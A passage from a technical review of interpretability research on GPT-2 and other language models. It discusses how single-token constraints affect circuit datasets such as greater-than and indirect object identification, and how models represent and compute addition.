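| heads from the original circuit | 71.3% | 76.8% |
| heads chosen by the program | 76.5% | 76.1% |

The programs' choices preserved most of GPT-2's performance. O'Neill and Bui write that their circuit significantly surpassed the full model on this task, but they report a slightly lower probability difference for the circuit (76.54% compared with 76.96%) and only a slightly higher cutoff sharpness (5.76% compared with 5.57%).

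The percentages aren't directly comparable with the 72.7% for the original circuit. Hanna and colleagues patched the MLP layers outside the circuit as well, which made their test harder. Many benchmark studies also report a different measure, called faithfulness:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula, m is the average task score, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with all heads patched or removed. O'Neill and Bui report a score of −40.3% for a fully corrupted GPT-2. With this baseline, the original circuit's heads have a faithfulness of (71.3 + 40.3) / (77.0 + 40.3), or 95%. Dividing 71.3 by 77.0 gives 93%, so the negative baseline makes the circuit look closer to the full model.

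Hsu and colleagues give −2.095 as the score with all heads removed. This can't be right for greater-than, because a probability difference can't be lower than −1. The same number appears in their results for another task, so it may be a copying error.

Later versions of the benchmark also differ from the original experiment. O'Neill and Bui's example prompt is "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20", whose start year is outside both of the original paper's year ranges. For the impossible version, they replace the final "20" with "19", so the war would end in an earlier century. Hsu and colleagues also use such impossible endings. In the "01" prompts, the century stays the same and only the last two digits of the start year change. A head that responds to mismatched centuries could therefore rank highly in the newer tests even if it doesn't carry YY.

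The reference circuit also changed slightly. Hsu and colleagues list eight attention heads, including head 6.1, while Hanna and colleagues' circuit for year ranges has seven. Hanna and colleagues found head 6.1 to be important only for the increasing number sequence.

Scoring only attention heads also leaves out the MLP layers, the most distinctive part of the original result. A program can therefore get a perfect score on this version of the benchmark without identifying any component that computes greater-than.

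## Names and answers limited to one token in circuit datasets

In the greater-than task, every start year had to split into two tokens at the same place. For names and ordinary words, researchers often require a single token instead. The best-known example is the dataset for indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which the expected next token is " Mary".

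### Choosing between two names

In this sentence, John, the subject, gives the drink, and Mary, the indirect object, receives it. Answering with the name that occurs only once solves the task.

The prompts come from 15 templates. In most of them, two people are together somewhere and one gives the other an object. In two templates, they argue and one then speaks to the other. Wang and colleagues used each template in two versions, with either the subject or the indirect object first. They took the names from a list of 100 English first names, which allows 9,900 ordered pairs, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every name, place and object was one token.

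"Interpretability in the Wild" scored the answers by the logit difference between the correct name and the other name, such as " Mary" and " John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other one. GPT-2 preferred the correct name in 99.3% of the prompts, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

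Later studies report lower accuracy for the same model, from 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) to 92.5% for one of the two name orders in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* by Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025). These studies probably count an answer as correct only if the model ranks it above every other token in the vocabulary, which is harder than ranking it above one other name.

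### Averages at fixed positions

Wang and colleagues explain that they chose one-token words to keep the prompts aligned when they averaged a head's activity. They needed these averages for mean ablation, which tests whether a head matters at a given position by replacing its output there with an average. The average comes from prompts with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". For head k at position t, it is

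ā(k, t) = (1/N) Σₓ a(k, t, x)

where a(k, t, x) is the head's output for prompt x, and the sum covers N prompts. If every word in the slots is one token, position 10 in this template always contains the name that begins the second clause. The average therefore keeps the information that a name is there, but not which name. With words of different lengths, the same average would mix names with commas and verbs.

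The circuit itself consists of heads at particular positions, which work in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and detect the repetition. Induction heads do the same by attending to the token after the first "John", where previous token heads have copied information about the name.
2. S-inhibition heads move this information to the end of the prompt.
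3. Name mover heads at the end attend to the names and copy them to the output. The S-inhibition heads make them attend less to "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

The circuit has 26 heads, including some backup heads and two that lower the correct name's score. On its own, it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit's description depends closely on one-token names, as the first step shows. If the subject's name took two tokens, the first token of its first occurrence would be followed by the rest of the name instead of the next word.

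### A name with two tokens

If the tokenizer splits the name "Marisol" into " Mar" and "isol", replacing Mary with Marisol in the prompt moves every later token one position to the right.

| Position | Prompt with Mary | Prompt with Marisol |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | " Mary" | " Mar" |
| 3 | " and" | "isol" |
| 4 | " John" | " and" |
| 5 | " went" | " John" |
| 10 | " John" | "," |
| 11 | " gave" | " John" |
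| 14 | " to" | " drink" |
| 15 | none | " to" |

A patch at position 10 would now replace a head's output at the second "John" with its output at a comma. If the answer changed, the researcher couldn't tell whether the different name or the mismatched positions caused it.

The score becomes ambiguous too. The probability of the full name is a product:

P(Marisol) = P(" Mar") · P("isol" after " Mar")

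Suppose the model gives " Mar" a probability of 40% and " John" 2%. The logit difference for the first token is then ln(0.40 / 0.02), or about 3.0, regardless of how likely "isol" is to follow " Mar". If "isol" follows with a probability of 90%, the full name Marisol has a probability of 36% and is 18 times as likely as John. If "isol" follows with a probability of only 10%, Marisol has a probability of 4% and is twice as likely as John.

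This score is useless when both names begin with the same token. If the subject is Marcel, the other person is Marisol, and the tokenizer splits their names into " Mar" and "cel" and " Mar" and "isol", the difference between their first-token logits is always zero, even if the model reliably chooses the right person. The researcher would have to compare the logits for "isol" and "cel" after " Mar". An induction head could help predict the second token by copying what followed " Mar" earlier, so the two parts of the name might depend on different heads.

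Shared pieces could also cause errors in the circuit. " Mar" would occur more than once, although the prompt names Marisol only once, so a head that detects repeated tokens could treat both names as repeated. When Wang and colleagues repeated both names by adding a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, GPT-2 gave the subject a higher probability than the indirect object in 23% of prompts, compared with 0.7% in the ordinary dataset. They didn't test names with shared pieces, which might cause a weaker form of the same error.

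Factual questions raise the scoring problem even more often, because many answers are several words long and so span several tokens. A study can keep such answers by scoring only the first token, but " New" doesn't distinguish New York from New Delhi. The score is informative only if the alternative answers begin with different tokens, and even then it doesn't show that the model would complete the answer correctly.

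### Filters for pronouns, sequences and acronyms

Pronouns need little filtering, since " he" and " she" are both single tokens. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a gender bias dataset of short phrases that mention a person's occupation and lead up to one of these pronouns. In the comparison prompt, "man" or "woman" replaces the occupation. The answer is always one token, but a two-token occupation would still shift the positions of later tokens relative to the comparison prompt. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) compared three methods for finding the components of GPT-2 small that contribute to gender bias.

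Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, applied the constraint to whole prompts. They studied how GPT-2 small continues numerals, number words and months, using lists such as "Kyle born in February. Anthony born in March. Madison born in". They chose to "use single tokens for all tokens in each sample", and filled the slots from 136 names and 100 items. They put a space before each number word because, without one, "eleven" takes two tokens and "seventeen" three. Larger numerals also caused trouble: for sequences between 500 and 600, the model's next token was sometimes a whole number such as "524" and sometimes only its first digit, "5". The main comparison used numbers from 1 to 12, to match the months.

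They also kept only prompts for which the correct answer was at least twice as probable as the incorrect one. This filter removes the model's clear failures, so the circuit describes how GPT-2 continues sequences when it succeeds.

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) required words and answers of more than one token. The model had to complete prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" with the three letters WVZ. Each of the three words had to be exactly two tokens long, with only the capital letter and the space before it in the first token. The acronym had to be three tokens long, one per letter.

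These conditions removed most of the available nouns and acronyms. Only 381 of 6,775 common nouns, or 5.6%, had the right split. Of the 17,576 possible three-letter combinations, 2,740 split into single letters. García-Carrasco and colleagues also excluded acronyms with Q, U or X, for which they had few nouns, and were left with 1,154. They later give this number as 152 and don't explain the difference. They built 800 prompts from these nouns and acronyms.

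This filter favours rare acronyms, because frequent ones such as "ABC" have their own tokens. García-Carrasco and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since GPT-2 couldn't have memorized the answers. They also report the same results for made-up words with one to three random tokens after the capital letter, so the circuit doesn't seem to depend on words of exactly two tokens.

To score an answer with three tokens, they calculated one logit difference for each letter, comparing it with the most likely wrong letter. The second and third predictions had the correct earlier letters in the prompt. The difference averaged 2.22, which means that the correct letter received about 90% of the probability it shared with its closest rival. (The paper calls this a 90.2% probability difference, but it is the correct letter's share of the two.)

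The main heads in this circuit attend from the last letter written to the capital letter of the next word. Replacing the earlier letters of the acronym with wrong ones made GPT-2 much worse at predicting the next letter. The model therefore uses the part of the answer it has already written to predict the rest, which a task with one-token answers can't show.

### Common names and missing pieces

The 99.3% figure for IOI comes from names that fit in one token, which are mostly common English first names that GPT-2 probably saw often in training. The model might do worse on rarer names or names from other languages, which the tokenizer is more likely to split.

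Some of the circuit's heads clearly work on almost any token, not just common names. Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-2 sequences of 100 tokens drawn uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary, followed by the same 100 tokens again, so rare tokens were as likely to appear as common ones. The circuit's two previous token heads attended to the preceding token more strongly than any other heads in the model. Its two main induction heads were among the five that attended most to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and the duplicate token heads also found repeated tokens. But the test didn't involve names made of several tokens, and the name mover heads' copying was tested only on names.

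One-token names also don't show how GPT-2 combines the pieces of a split name. The model can combine " Mar" and "isol" only at "isol" or later, but it has to start with " Mar" when it writes the name at the end of the prompt. A name mover head might attend to the first piece, the last piece or both, and another component might have to connect the two. The IOI dataset can't distinguish these possibilities because all of its names are one token.

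A dataset that fits one tokenizer may not fit another. Haklay and colleagues gave the greater-than prompts to Llama-3-8B, and its accuracy was zero. Llama's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so a prompt that ends with "17" breaks the year where the model is not used to seeing it split. The model mostly produced whitespace, so the result doesn't show whether it can compare years.

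Lan and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Llama-2, which splits 10, 11 and 12 into separate digits. They tested Llama-2 only on numerals from 1 to 9, but GPT-2 on 1 to 12, so their comparison of the two models' circuits uses slightly different tasks.

### Separating position from identity

The best argument for the constraint is that some experiments would be very hard to interpret without it. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how the S-inhibition heads shift the name movers' attention away from the subject. The heads could pass on the subject's name (a token signal) or the place where it first occurred (a position signal).

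To separate the two, they patched in the S-inhibition heads' output from altered prompts. Exchanging the first two names reversed the position signal. Replacing the names with random ones removed useful information about the subject's identity but left the positions unchanged. Making the indirect object the subject reversed both signals. Combinations of these changes gave six average logit differences:

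| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference by more than 4 in every row. Reversing the token signal lowered it by about 2. Wang and colleagues found that a simple formula predicts all six results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

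logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the reversed one.

If the names had different numbers of tokens, replacing one would also move the tokens after it, so the experiment couldn't change identity while holding position fixed. Using one-token names made it possible to measure the effects of identity and position separately. This is a good reason to start with them, but it doesn't show that the same effects occur with longer names.

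Some changes in position seem to have little effect on the model itself. When Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer opening, the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56), as long as the distance between the two mentions of the subject stayed the same. GPT-2 might therefore process a prompt with a longer name well even when the usual patching method can't compare it with a prompt containing a shorter name.

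### Grouping tokens into spans

Many automated programs avoid the alignment problem by adding up each component's effects over all positions. Haklay and colleagues show that this can be misleading. If a connection has an effect of +10 at one position and −10 at another, the sum is zero, although the connection matters at both. A connection with small effects at many positions can also rank above one with a large effect at a single position.

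They measured the first problem on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by ranking the model's connections with and without this cancellation. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings from different samples of the data. The second problem caused a difference of 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

Their program, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each connection separately at each position. It avoids running the model once for every possible patch by estimating the effect from a gradient:

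g ≈ (z* − z) · ∇M

Here z is a component's output for the original prompt, z* is its output for the altered prompt, and ∇M measures how a small change in the input to the next component affects the task score M. The program extends this estimate to attention, so it can also score connections from an earlier token to a later one.

For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues group the tokens into spans. A schema lists the spans that every prompt must contain, in order, such as the event, the start year and the end year. "War" and "Black Plague" then both count as the event, although the second takes more tokens. The score of a connection between two spans is the average, over all prompts, of the summed scores between their tokens:

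g(A → B) = (1/|D|) Σₓ Σ gₓ(i → j), with token i in span A and token j in span B

where D is the set of prompts. Suppose a connection from the event to the last token has a score of 6 for "war". For "Black Plague", it has 1 for the first word and 4 for the second, which makes 5. The average for the span is 5.5. To test the finished circuit on a particular prompt, the program converts each selected connection back into connections between that prompt's actual tokens.

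Haklay and colleagues wrote schemas by hand and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce them from example prompts. The automatic schemas worked better when Claude also received a list of the tokens that most affected the studied model's answer. Circuits built from these schemas generally matched the model's top answer as often as circuits built from handwritten ones. Position-aware circuits also needed far fewer connections than ordinary circuits to reach the same level of agreement with the model.

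However, spans can hide differences between the tokens inside them. In the greater-than task, the schema that Claude wrote without the extra list put all four digits of the start year in one span. Small circuits based on it matched GPT-2 less well than those based on the human schema, which separated the century from the last two digits. Scores with opposite signs can also cancel within a span, as they do when a program adds up whole prompts. If " Mar" scores +5 and "isol" scores −5, the span for Marisol scores zero.

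The published tests don't show how well the method handles split names. The IOI prompts came from Wang and colleagues and used one-token names, so only the other spans varied in length. A third task, based on the WinoBias test of gender bias, used 32 single-token professions. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to separate the IOI prompts that begin with the subject from those that begin with the indirect object.

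Spans make it possible to compare longer inputs but don't provide a way to score longer answers. The letter-by-letter scores from the acronym study could be used for that. In an IOI dataset with two-token names, each name could be a span, with a logit difference calculated for each of its tokens. Some tests would also need to keep the tokens separate, in case GPT-2 uses them differently.

### Answers in newer benchmarks

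The newer tools still rely heavily on one-token answers. Hsu and colleagues' program can find a head at a specific position, but they evaluated it on IOI, greater-than and a task about Python function descriptions, which all have single-token answers. O'Neill and Bui used the same three tasks and gave all the prompts in a dataset the same number of tokens so they would fit into one array. They then averaged each head's output over all positions, which discarded the positional alignment.

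The version of the IOI dataset that *Beyond Patching* describes still stores one correct token for each prompt. In one example, Lauren and Laura are working at the office, and Lauren decides to give someone a kiss. " Lauren" and " Laura" are separate single tokens, so their similar spelling doesn't affect the score. It would if the names were split into several tokens and shared the first one.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* chose IOI partly because a single-token answer makes success easy to score. The study compares GPT-2's activity on prompts it gets right and prompts it gets wrong, so it needs a clear boundary between the two. With names of several tokens, it would also need a rule for classifying answers that start correctly and end wrongly.

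*CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen programs for finding circuits in one software library and lets researchers use their own datasets without writing a separate implementation for each task. This could make it easier to check whether circuits found with common one-token names also account for GPT-2's behaviour with other names.

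## Addition studied with one-token numbers

Studies of arithmetic also often use only single-token numbers, which limits the size of the operands and answers. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for the layers that produce the answer. Later researchers studied how those layers calculate it. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe numbers as sets of repeating patterns, like the positions of several clock hands. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models add up the effects of many narrow rules.

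| Study | Main model | Operands | Answers to sums | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-J | 1 to 300 | up to 300 | patching whole layers |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, trained further on addition | 0 to 260 | up to 520 | removing repeating patterns from layer outputs |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0 to 300 | up to 600 | classifying and switching off neurons |
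| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 0 to 99 | up to 198 | fitting a formula and patching in the result |

Most of these limits come from the tokenizer. Stolfo and colleagues stopped at 300 because larger numbers can take several tokens. Zhou and colleagues chose 260 because twice that is 520, which they give as GPT-2 XL's largest one-token number. Kantamneni and Tegmark give 361 as the largest for GPT-J because they count numbers with a leading space. They used only two-digit operands so that every answer would be one token in all three of their models. Nikankin and colleagues chose 300 to save computing time, but removed every prompt whose answer took more than one token, which excluded sums above 520 in GPT-J.

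Stolfo and colleagues also tested the original LLaMA, whose tokenizer gives every digit its own token. With that model, they could use only problems with one-digit answers.

### Finding the layers that produce the answer

Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-J on pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers. They patched one layer's activity from the first question into the second and measured how far the prediction moved toward the first answer, r, and away from the second, r′:

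IE = ½ · [(P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′)]

P is the probability before the patch and P\* is the probability after it. If the patch raises the probability of r from 2% to 6% and lowers that of r′ from 60% to 40%, the effect is ½ · (2 + 0.5) = 1.25.

Three parts of the model mattered most. The first MLP layer processed the operands at their own positions, attention in layers 11 to 18 carried information to the last token, and MLP layers around layer 20 then processed that information there.

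To find out whether these late MLP layers held the operands or the answer, the researchers used pairs of addition problems with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. At the last token, the later half of the MLP layers accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect when the results differed, but 4.4% when the results were the same. These layers therefore add information about the answer. Their share was also low when GPT-J only repeated a number from the prompt (8.7%) or recalled a fact (4.2%).

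Nikankin and colleagues found a similar route in Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads each copied one operand or the operator to the last position, and the correct answer could be read from that position starting at layer 16. Neither result explains how the MLP layers turn two operands into a sum.

### Numbers as positions on several circles

Suppose that a clock hand moves one step for each number and returns to its starting point after T steps. With T = 10, the hand is in the same position for 7, 17 and 27, so it records the last digit. With T = 2, it records whether the number is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that a model stores a number as several such positions, plus a component that grows steadily with its size. They write the vector for the number a as

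helix(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. B(a) contains nine values, two for each circle and one for the number itself. The matrix C turns them into a vector of the model's size. A single circle combined with a steady rise traces a spiral, or helix, which gave the formula its name.

The model can then add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. For 27 + 38, this gives:

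| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 38 | Sum, less full turns | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 136.8° | 234° | 65 and 165 |

Adding two-digit operands gives 199 possible answers, from 0 to 198. The first circle leaves 99 of them and the second leaves 20. The third confirms that the answer ends in 5, and the fourth leaves only 65 and 165. The steadily growing component then separates these two.

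The circle with period 100 would be enough on its own only if the angles were exact. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart on it, so an error of 16° would leave every number from 61 to 69 possible, as well as 161 to 169. On the circle with period 10, neighbours are 36° apart, so the same error still leaves 5 as the only possible last digit. The model combines the approximate value from the period-100 circle with the last digit from the circles with shorter periods.

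Carrying also needs no separate step. The ones digits 7 and 8 add up to 15, so the hand with period 10 moves past zero to 5, and the hand with period 100 shows the tens.

At the output, each circle can raise the logits of the numbers that fit its angle. If all four circles had equal weight, the score of a possible answer y would be

score(y) = Σ_T cos(2π(a + b − y) / T)

| Possible answer | Difference from 65 | Score |
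|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 64 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 63 | 2 | 1.49 |
| 60 | 5 | −0.05 |
| 55 | 10 | 3.81 |

The number 55 matches 65 on three of the four circles, so it is much easier to confuse with 65 than 64 is. A model that adds this way should therefore often be wrong by exactly 10.

### Evidence that models use the circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J answered 80.5% of their 10,000 addition problems correctly. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the problem required a carry, as they would be if the model were forgetting carries. The researchers attribute these errors to the step that turns the completed sum into logits.

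They also tested the formula by patching, which meant running GPT-J on a sum with a different first operand and replacing that operand's vector. Restoring the complete original vector raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34. A vector built from the nine-term formula raised it by 7.21. A general nine-dimensional compression of the original vectors raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. When they fitted the formula to the numbers in random order, it no longer had a useful effect.

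The researchers report that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both operands to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. The researchers could not identify how layers 14 to 18 calculate the sum, but they suspect that these layers use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, as an earlier model of clock-like addition does.

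Zhou and colleagues found repeating patterns with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 XL's number embeddings and in the outputs of its later layers. For 15 + 93, for example, the MLP in layer 33 promoted even numbers, while many other layers favoured numbers close to 108. The researchers then tested the effect of removing either the fast patterns (those with periods of about 10 or less) or the slow ones. The table gives the accuracy after each removal, compared with 99.7% before.

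| Layers changed | Slow patterns removed | Fast patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers were thus essential for the answer's size, while attention contributed more to its exact value. Their roles overlap, however, since removing fast patterns from both did much more damage than removing them from attention alone. The errors were also consistent with these roles, as answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100 when slow patterns were removed from the MLP layers, but by less than 6 when fast patterns were removed from attention.

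Much of this structure comes from training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on addition from random starting values, it reached only 54% accuracy. When they gave it GPT-2's existing embeddings and trained only the other weights, it reached 100% in all five runs. The embeddings already contained information about each number that made addition easier to learn.

They also found that all errors by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, and took this as a sign that these models use similar patterns. This is weak evidence, because any method that handles the tens separately, including written addition with a mistaken carry, can produce such errors.

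### Patterns that are present but not usable

A repeating pattern in the embeddings doesn't prove that a model can use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. A count has no arithmetic ability, so its peaks must come from how people use numbers, such as their preference for round ones.

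A one-dimensional example based on their proof shows how the pattern can be present but useless. Write each number as n = r + 2m, where r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and give it the embedding

e(n) = r + Bm

For the numbers from 0 to 999, m runs from 0 to 499. If B is 0.001, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.499 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.499, so a single threshold separates them. If B is 1, the even numbers lie between 0 and 499 and the odd ones between 1 and 500, so no single threshold separates them. The averages of the two groups differ by exactly 1 in both cases, so the peak at period 2 is equally strong.

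Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored at chance, although its embeddings had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer's. When they replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the original frequencies, the transformer's embeddings kept their peaks, but the classifier fell to chance.

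These results weaken arguments that rely on the peaks alone. They matter less for the main claims of Zhou and colleagues and of Kantamneni and Tegmark, because both groups changed the patterns inside the model and observed the effect on its answers.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues started from individual neurons. In Llama 3 8B, they needed only 200 neurons in each of the middle and late MLP layers, about 1.5%, to account for most of the model's behaviour on arithmetic. They recorded how active each neuron was for every pair of operands, and sorted the neurons by the rules that their activity seemed to follow:

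- Range rules apply when an operand or the answer is within certain limits. One neuron promotes answers in the 250s.
- Modulo rules apply when a number leaves a certain remainder. One neuron responds to operands that leave 2 when divided by 5.
- Digit-pattern rules apply to numbers with certain digits, such as answers ending in 64.
- Some neurons respond to other properties, such as two equal operands.

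The rules can determine the answer together even if none does so alone. For 27 + 38, suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logits of all numbers from 60 to 69, and another adds 1 to the logits of all numbers ending in 5. Only 65 receives both increases, so it has the highest logit.

The classification covered 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Switching off all neurons of one type reduced accuracy by an average of 29%, from a baseline of 95%, on prompts to which the rule applied, and had less effect on other prompts. The limited drop is consistent with the theory, since several rules support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the final model and at earlier stages of training.

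The 91% share is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers chose the rule types after looking at the neurons, tested many ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and accepted a match if 60% of the prompts fit the rule. They acknowledge that people may impose their own categories on a model. The experiments that switch off neurons are better evidence because they test whether the categories predict which answers fail.

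#### How far the two accounts agree

The two accounts partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that promotes all answers ending in 5 follows a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, while the pattern of one that promotes a range of answers resembles part of a slow wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons as sums of waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real inputs with these approximations kept about 75% of the performance. The circles could therefore describe how a model stores numbers, and the rules could describe how individual neurons use them.

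Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. Some of the neurons they studied don't fit the four circles well, such as a subtraction neuron that responds to answers divisible by 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods, and they found weaker evidence for the clock in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J.

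The two accounts still differ on how general the calculation is. Adding angles is the same operation for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of rules can cover some sums better than others. Nikankin and colleagues found uneven results in Llama 3 8B. The sums it got wrong had at least as many matching rules as those it got right, but the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support. This favours a loose collection of rules, though an imprecise clock could also give some answers too little support.

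Accuracy also depends on the range. GPT-J solved 80.5% of sums with operands up to 99, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' test with operands up to 300. The range may not explain the whole gap, because only the first test's prompt included an instruction to output just a number. But Kantamneni and Tegmark also saw a sharp break at 100 in GPT-J's number representations, even though 99 and 100 are both single tokens, so a calculation that works below 100 may not work for larger numbers.

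### Carrying between tokens

With longer numbers, the model has to add several pairs of tokens and connect the results. If each token holds a fixed number of digits, written addition still works. Let aₖ and bₖ be the operands' tokens in column k, counted from the right, and let D be 10 for one-digit tokens or 1,000 for three-digit tokens. The answer's token and the next carry are

sₖ = (aₖ + bₖ + cₖ) mod D

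cₖ₊₁ = 1 if aₖ + bₖ + cₖ ≥ D, otherwise 0

A model with three-digit tokens splits 347812 into 347 and 812, and 231465 into 231 and 465. To add the two numbers, it has to carry 1 from the right-hand tokens, because 812 + 465 = 1,277. The left-hand tokens then give 347 + 231 + 1 = 579. The model writes from left to right, so it has to compute whether the right-hand tokens reach 1,000 before it writes 579, and so before it has written their sum.

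These equations don't fit GPT-2's uneven number tokens, because D would change within a number and between operands. Later models have more regular number tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and the early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits.

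One-digit tokens make the columns clear, but the model must anticipate more carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) examined Gemma and Mistral, which use such tokens, as they wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum. A classifier could read that digit accurately from the models' activity, the second digit less accurately, and the last digit with less than 24% accuracy. The paper infers that these models look ahead only one column.

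This works for most sums but not for 147 + 255 = 402. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the ones digits do. The tens digits alone therefore don't determine whether the answer begins with 3 or 4. Llama 3 has to output all three digits as one token, so it must compute the complete answer first.

Addition becomes easier if the model writes the last digit first. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of models that can fill in an answer's digits in any order, explains why. The model can work out the next carry from the two operand digits and the answer digit in the column just completed. If the operand digits add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is one. If they add up to 9, an answer digit of 9 means no carry and 0 means a carry. The model therefore never has to trace carries through several columns, however long the numbers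 are.

A model can also keep the usual order for its final answer but write out the intermediate steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studies prompts in which each line gives two digits, the incoming carry, their sum, the digit to write and the outgoing carry. Because the carry is in the text, the researchers could change it without changing the other numbers. They also compared the probabilities of 14 and 15 as the result of "6+8+1" to see whether the model had included the carry. Each line is again a small sum with a short answer, so the circuits found with one-token numbers might compute the sum within each column, while the written procedure passes the carry to the next column.

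### Components that reappear in longer numbers

Periodic patterns also occur in numbers of several tokens. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) used a classifier built from sine waves to read earlier parts of a number from the vector at its last token. The classifier recovered the immediately preceding part with 99% accuracy, but its results worsened quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. A model can thus collect the parts of a moderately long number in one vector, which it would need to do before treating them as a single quantity.

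Fu and colleagues found that splitting numbers can encourage circular representations. They trained models from scratch on addition alone. When the answers took several three-digit tokens, the models had to calculate each token modulo 1,000 and developed circular representations. With one-token answers, the result varied with the training algorithm. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 XL, trained from random initial weights, learned one-token addition without developing periodic patterns. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and many of its errors were off by one.

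Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for separate parts of the model that handle the ones, tens and hundreds. They mainly studied Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which have single tokens for all three-digit numbers, and found a different group of MLP neurons for each digit position. They then replaced a group's activity during one sum with its activity during another. For example, they gave Llama 3 8B the sum 347 + 231 = 578, but replaced the activity of the ones neurons with their activity during 261 + 512 = 773, and the model output 573.

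In systematic tests on addition, such patches changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the ones, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for the larger Llama 3 70B were between 15% and 33.5%. About 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the groups. The groups do specialize in different digits, but they are much larger than the sets of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

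Baeumel and colleagues found similar groups in Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes one digit at a time. Processing digits separately therefore doesn't depend on having a separate token for each digit. But the main experiments used sums without carries, where each column is independent anyway. The researchers report that Llama 3 8B uses the same mechanisms for sums with carries.

Carries are hard to isolate because they change the answer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that explain models' inner workings, includes a test for the carry from the ones to the tens. The carry seemed to appear in the middle layers at the last token. But in the test prompts, the carry always changed with the tens digit of the answer, so the benchmark's developers think the signal probably represents that digit.

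Other recent studies separate the carry from the output more clearly:

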